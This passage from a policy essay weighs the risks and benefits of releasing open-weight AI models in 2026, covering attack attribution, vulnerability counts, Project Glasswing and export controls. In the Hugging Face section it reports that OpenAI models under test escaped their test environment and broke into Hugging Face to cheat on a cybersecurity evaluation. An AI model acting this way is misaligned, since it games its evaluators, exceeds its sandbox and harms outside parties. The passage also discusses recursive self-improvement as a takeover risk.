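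### Why few attacks can be traced to a model

A lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence against misuse for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers have no usage records for privately run copies. CSET describes both the spread and the misuse of open models as hard to track.

This also distorts the comparison between open and closed models. Saxe cites two of the best-known accounts of AI-assisted hacking, one of criminal extortion and one of an espionage campaign. Both come from Anthropic, which could see the activity because the attackers were using Claude. If a group did the same with a private copy of GLM-5.3, the victim might know only that someone had broken in. A list of documented cases would then make closed models look more heavily misused even if criminals preferred open ones.

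A simple calculation indicates how much the silence of September could tell anyone. Suppose that investigators publicly trace either 10% or 30% of the serious attacks that use a particular open model, and that each attack has an independent chance of being one of them. The chance that the public hears of none is then:

| Serious attacks using the model | If investigators trace 10% | If investigators trace 30% |
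|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | Less than 0.1% |

Nobody knows the true rate, and it would be lower over a month than over a year because investigations take time. On these figures, a month without reported attacks is reasonable evidence that there weren't dozens of serious ones, but poor evidence that there weren't a handful. It is better evidence that no attack crippled infrastructure, since people would notice that whether or not they knew which model was responsible.

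### Why disclosures are not a count of attacks

The October disclosures have the opposite weakness. They are easy to count but provide little evidence of harm. A disclosure means someone found a flaw and told the software's owner or the public. That person is often a defender, so a rise in disclosures can mean software is getting safer, although the patch-gap experiment gives a reason for caution.

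Many of the flaws were probably found without open-weight models. Closed models find vulnerabilities too, and Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give defenders early access to their strongest models for this purpose. Attributing the October wave to GLM-5.3 because it followed the model's release would ignore this work.

The most useful figures come from VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers exploit. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

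If the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays steady while the total rises, the number exploited rises too. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, and half as many would include 700. The figures therefore suggest that attackers exploited roughly twice as many flaws as in the year before, which fits Lambert's description of an acceleration better than either a catastrophe or business as usual.

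Even that is a loose measure of harm. One exploited flaw might affect a single company and another millions of computers. Attackers may also take months to use a flaw disclosed in October, so the share for 2026 could still rise. And estimating GLM-5.3's marginal risk would require knowing whether the attacker used it, a closed model or no AI at all, which can't be determined just from the fact that a flaw was exploited.

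## Policy arguments about the costs of restricting release

Withholding a model's weights has downsides too, and the 2024 framework gives no way to weigh them. So even if everyone agreed that publishing a model would lead to three extra attacks a year, that wouldn't settle whether the developer should withhold the weights. Advocates of openness argue that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and deprives defenders and researchers of models they can inspect and run. They add that restriction achieves little if people can download an equally capable model from another country.

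Many people on both sides of these arguments have a commercial stake in them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

### Concentration of power

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, argues that limits on access let a few companies and US agencies decide who may use the strongest models and what answers those users get. Its main evidence is what happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

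On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), an older model answered instead. Anthropic told users about the switch in every case except distillation. Researchers objected, and two days later the company apologised and made those switches visible too.

The next day, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, another think tank.

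These events are good evidence that customers of a closed service depend on decisions they cannot influence. No agency could have switched off copies of an open-weight model overnight. But the events are weaker evidence against temporarily withholding one particularly dangerous model. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and objects mainly to the precedent, which less friendly companies could exploit.

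Open weights also spread power less widely than the argument suggests, because the largest models take a lot of hardware to run and a leading company can publish one model while keeping a better one for itself. But they do provide an alternative that no foreign government can withdraw, which matters most to countries that would otherwise rely entirely on American services.

Amodei wants a law requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say this could amount to regulatory capture, because rules meant to improve safety could make it harder for smaller competitors to release models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the dispute. Having a government body run and pay for the tests would meet part of this objection, but it would add to the government power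 that worries the Stimson Center. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

The Stimson Center also argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from better defences. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. That cut would weaken American defences, but restricting a model doesn't require it. A government can limit access for six months and use that time to help people patch their software.

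### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems, and its security team used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 in the response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them.

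Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the attack to the company's own monitoring system, which uses an unnamed language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. This helped the team reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that the company used GLM-5.2 both to detect the attack and to understand its scope, but the disclosure confirms only the second claim.

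The team had first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware also let Hugging Face avoid sending stolen credentials to an outside company.

Open weights did help with the investigation, but the incident is a limited argument for publishing more capable models because GLM-5.2 was already available. Anyone who judges a new release by the risk it adds should also judge it by the benefit it adds, which here means whatever a newer model could have done that GLM-5.2 could not. Sacks cited the incident as proof that safeguards had impaired defence, but that is as much a reason to loosen a closed model's safeguards for defenders as to publish its weights. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against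 safety measures on hosted models.

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that the attack came from a group of OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing with their safeguards off. The models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Withholding weights did not prevent this attack, because the models ran on their developer's systems.

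### Vetted access

Advocates of restriction reply that developers can give trusted defenders what they need without releasing model weights. By May 2026, Anthropic had started such a scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models with some safeguards removed. A company that had enrolled before an attack might avoid the refusals that Hugging Face met. The company would still have to send its logs to Anthropic, so the scheme replaces only one of the two benefits that GLM-5.2 provided.

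Vetting also leaves people out. The programmer antirez argues that open-source maintainers outside these schemes find fewer flaws than they otherwise could, while well-resourced attackers find other ways to get capable models. Anthropic widened access in August. It put Mythos 5 into its code-scanning product, planned a larger verification programme and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). However, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out, the scanner's customers receive the model's findings and cannot use the model directly. That is enough for someone who wants a list of bugs, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed a model to read its logs.

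Safety researchers have a similar complaint, since some experiments require changing a model's weights or examining its internals. Casper and colleagues say that open weights allow more open research and testing. A developer can let outsiders study a closed model in depth, but it chooses who they are and can turn away critics.

How much these losses matter depends partly on the field. Amodei rejected the industry letter's suggestion that open weights favour defenders over attackers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His statement for Anthropic gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. A software company can sometimes send out a fix within days, but there is no comparably fast way to vaccinate a population.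 The benefit to defenders is a better argument for publishing models good at cybersecurity than for publishing models good at virology.

### Project Glasswing as a test of a head start

The best available evidence on whether restricting release gains useful time comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The project began on 7 April 2026. If GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight equivalent, the organisations' head start lasted until late August.

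Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports early results from large organisations. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count:

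| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms checked only about a sixth of the candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

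Critics often cite a lower count of 217 fixes, which comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and was repeated in the trade press by Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reconciles this count with the higher one of 629. Maintainers have published fixes for 629 flaws, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, and 217 of these are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The larger figure is the better measure of repaired software. Neither includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, which may be the project's main achievement.

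The timing is more awkward for Anthropic than the totals. On 8 September, less than two weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, VulnCheck counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. Over the next eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates and marked 15 more as fixed. The ledger undercounts fixes, as the figure of 629 shows, and Anthropic updates it only occasionally. Still, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were unfixed by the time anyone could download a model of similar ability.

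There were too few people to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic acknowledged this in May, by which time some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. Poor reports also waste these people's time. VulnCheck says that the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess.

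VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful head start for defenders could also explain the low number, as it could the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has an interest in its own interpretation.

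Glasswing worked best for organisations that own their code and can pay people to repair it. For volunteer projects, a longer period of restricted access would have helped only if fixes had kept coming. The money for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August might have done more good if it had come in April.

### Substitution by Chinese models

Michael Schiffer argued in Just Security in August that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones, so they will build on whatever open models exist.

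Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 illustrates his point. It came the day after the US government blocked Anthropic's models, an article in Lawfare notes. Z.ai must have trained its model long before the block, so the block did not cause the release. But customers who had just lost access to an American model could immediately download a Chinese one. Uren says American companies also download Chinese open models because the models are cheaper, can run on the companies' own hardware, and have proved capable at security work.

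The availability of foreign substitutes weakens the case for withholding a model only if that model is no more capable than the best foreign open-weight model. In Raschka's December figures, the best American open-weight model trails the closed frontier by almost three months more than Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro does. An American developer could close much of that gap without giving misusers more general ability than they can already download, provided the release meets the earlier conditions for a true duplicate. A company that published the weights of a current frontier model would give everyone abilities that no Chinese open model yet offers.

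Schiffer is also concerned about American influence. A country that restricted release could lose influence over how the world uses AI, even if the restriction made everyone safer. In another Lawfare article, Chinmayi Sharma considers dependence on free Chinese models a bigger problem than misuse, which dominates the debate. Hedlin's proposal for safer American open models would address both concerns if developers could make safeguards last, but the fine-tuning experiments give little reason to expect that soon.

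An agreement with China could limit substitution directly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Uren suspected that month that the flow of highly capable open models was ending, because a government so concerned with control would not tolerate dangerous ones for long. The weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have come out since, so his prediction has not yet come true. The Chinese government has its own reasons to want limits, so an agreement is conceivable, but none exists and its benefits should not be counted yet.

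### What export controls can reach

Governments could also try to limit the spread of models through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work once weights are public, but "only at the right chokepoints".

American law has so far left published weights unrestricted. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain closed models, but it exempted models with public weights. *The open weight paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. According to another Tech Policy Press article, the Commerce Department does not currently enforce the licensing requirement, and open models were exempted because they cannot be contained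 after publication.

The government could instead require an export licence before publication. According to an article in Just Security, developers would then have to verify who their users were, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse. They would also not bind Chinese companies. Such a rule could still stop an American developer from being the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability, which is when withholding a model does the most good. Export law is a doubtful instrument for this, since a domestic safety rule could do the same without depending on anyone's nationality.

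Hardware is easier to control. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials can track goods by serial number. Amodei's first proposal is to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them from authoritarian governments. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would find it harder to train the next model and to serve the current one to many customers, but a criminal in another country could still rent enough computing power to run a copy of GLM-5.3.

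His second proposal, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, would help only as much as Chinese developers depend on distillation. Uren reports that both Lambert and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubt that it explains as much of those developers' progress as American officials suggest. Amodei doesn't think the United States should simply ban its own companies from using Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a ban would do little to stop hostile governments or other bad actors from using them.

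### The view that closed development is more dangerous

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI think this debate is about the wrong models. One of them, danielms, sees the greatest danger in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. Current open-weight models aren't capable enough to start this process, and developers outside the leading companies lack the computing power to attempt it with them. The leading companies' internal models are far better at AI research, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. For this reason, danielms points to a bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would pause frontier development.

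This argument is about priorities and doesn't rebut the evidence on misuse. Someone could accept it entirely and still think Z.ai should have withheld GLM-5.3, because a criminal can do harm with a model that could never improve itself. If a halt stopped closed companies while open developers continued, open models could reach the frontier within months, and the halt would then have to cover them too.

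In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, proposes slowing frontier development with a law that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Ball also expects open weights to slow development, but he means this as a criticism, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Even if Gold and Ball are right about investment, the proposed law exempts models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones danielms fears most. It would also require Anthropic to publish Fable's weights on the day of release, leaving defenders no head start.
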